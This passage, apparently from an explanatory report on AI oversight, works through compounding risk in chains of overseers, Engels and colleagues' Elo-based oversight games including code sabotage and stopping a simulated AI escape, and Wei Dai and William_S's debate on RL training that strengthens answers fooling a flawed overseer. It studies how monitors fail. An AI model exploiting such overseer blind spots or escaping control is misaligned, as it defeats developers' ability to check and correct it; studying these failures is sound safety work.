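Under this approach, whether a tenth round is acceptable depends on how well the overseer can check the tenth system. Suppose every check has a 1% chance of passing a system that corrupts all the later ones. The total risk is then 9.6% over ten rounds and 63% over a hundred. But if each overseer is enough better than the last to halve that chance, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many rounds the developer runs.

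Engels and colleagues tried to quantify such chains. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and gave the players Elo ratings. They then modelled a series of steps in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. The series succeeds only if every step does. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each one but creates more chances to fail.

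In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable system. Their formulas then give these chances of success.

| Steps | Each step | Whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

The best number of steps here is two, so an analysis of the method can single out a number. But that number is not very robust. If the overseer's advantage were 400 points, three steps would be slightly better than two, and both would succeed about half the time.

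Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, the success rate was 51.7% in a debate game, where a judge has to work out which of two arguing models is right. The rate was between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games, where overseers had to identify a secret killer, find sabotage in computer code, or stop a simulated AI from escaping. These rates are far below the standards for aircraft and reactors. They may be too pessimistic about real development, because every failure in the model is final, whereas a developer who noticed a failure could go back a step.

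The 2026 post on approval-directed agents describes two further problems, which it credits to the researcher Abram Demski. Hugh can't rate billions of plans, so a trained imitation of him has to do it, and nobody knows what happens when the imitation's ratings differ from Hugh's. Hugh may also be unable to judge the plans at all. The post's example is an AI's plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to Hugh.

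Bootstrapping also relies on each new agent being only slightly smarter than the last, which may not be true of real systems. In a comment on Wei Dai's 2019 *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification), a reader wrote that they had once expected the first distilled model to be roughly human-level, but had since learned that it would be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others. Hugh might be able to check some of its work but not the rest.

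### Long training and the overseer's errors

William_S also described a version of iterated amplification that uses reinforcement learning. The overseer, a group of copies of the current model, rates each answer, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the overseer had weaknesses and training continued for a long time. Sooner or later, even without trying to fool the overseer, the model would happen to give a bad answer that earned a high rating. Training would make that answer more probable, until the model gave it most of the time.

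A long run is likely to include an answer that fools the overseer, even if such answers are rare. If one answer in a million fools the overseer, a run that samples 5.7 million answers, like the one in the auditing example, has a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

Wei Dai suggested quantilizing instead of maximizing. William_S agreed that the problem was real, and the original post had already warned that a series of updates could take the system far from its human demonstrators. But William_S thought imitation had the same problem, because the people being imitated can also search for the answer that the overseer rates highest. Developers could tell these people to search less, but this might make the system less capable, and someone would first have to work out what kind of limited search is safe.

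William_S offered two hopes. In the first, the overseer uses more computing power on each new answer as training goes on. If some finite amount of computing power is enough to expose each bad answer, training might continue indefinitely without the overseer accepting one. In the second, the overseer rejects many answers that are probably good to avoid accepting any bad ones. William_S called both hopes IOUs because somebody still had to show they would work. In a later list, Wei Dai added that people working on iterated amplification usually have reinforcement learning in mind for distillation, and that the existing literature seemed to have neglected this problem.

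The best argument for a cap is that a limit on the density ratio works even when the overseer gives a bad answer a perfect rating. Against this, the strongest objection is that a cap leaves the overseer's weaknesses in place. Developers will eventually want to search hard for good answers, so they will need an overseer that stays reliable under that search, and once they have one they can run as many rounds as they like.

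The extent to which checking can replace a cap depends on whether the overseer keeps making the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the clerk starts with a one-in-a-million risk, and each round can double it. Suppose that after each round, the overseer inspects the new policy and the developer removes any disasters the overseer finds. The table gives the largest number of rounds that keeps the risk at or below one in a thousand.

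| Share of disasters the overseer misses | If the misses are random each time | If the overseer always misses the same kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9 |
| 60% | 37 | 10 |
| 40% | No cap needed | 11 |
| 1% | No cap needed | 16 |

If each round doubles the risk of disaster and the overseer misses a random 40% of disasters, the risk ends each round at 0.8 times its previous level, so the developer can continue indefinitely. If the overseer always misses the same kinds of disaster, the risk of those disasters keeps doubling. Even an overseer that catches 99% of disasters then allows only seven more rounds than having no overseer.

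Wei Dai's objection suggests that the last column is more realistic, because training strengthens whichever bad answers the overseer can't detect. If William_S's first hope is right, this problem would be solved, since a more powerful overseer would eventually detect each kind of mistake. But extra computing power doesn't help if the overseer applies the wrong standard, such as customers' star ratings.
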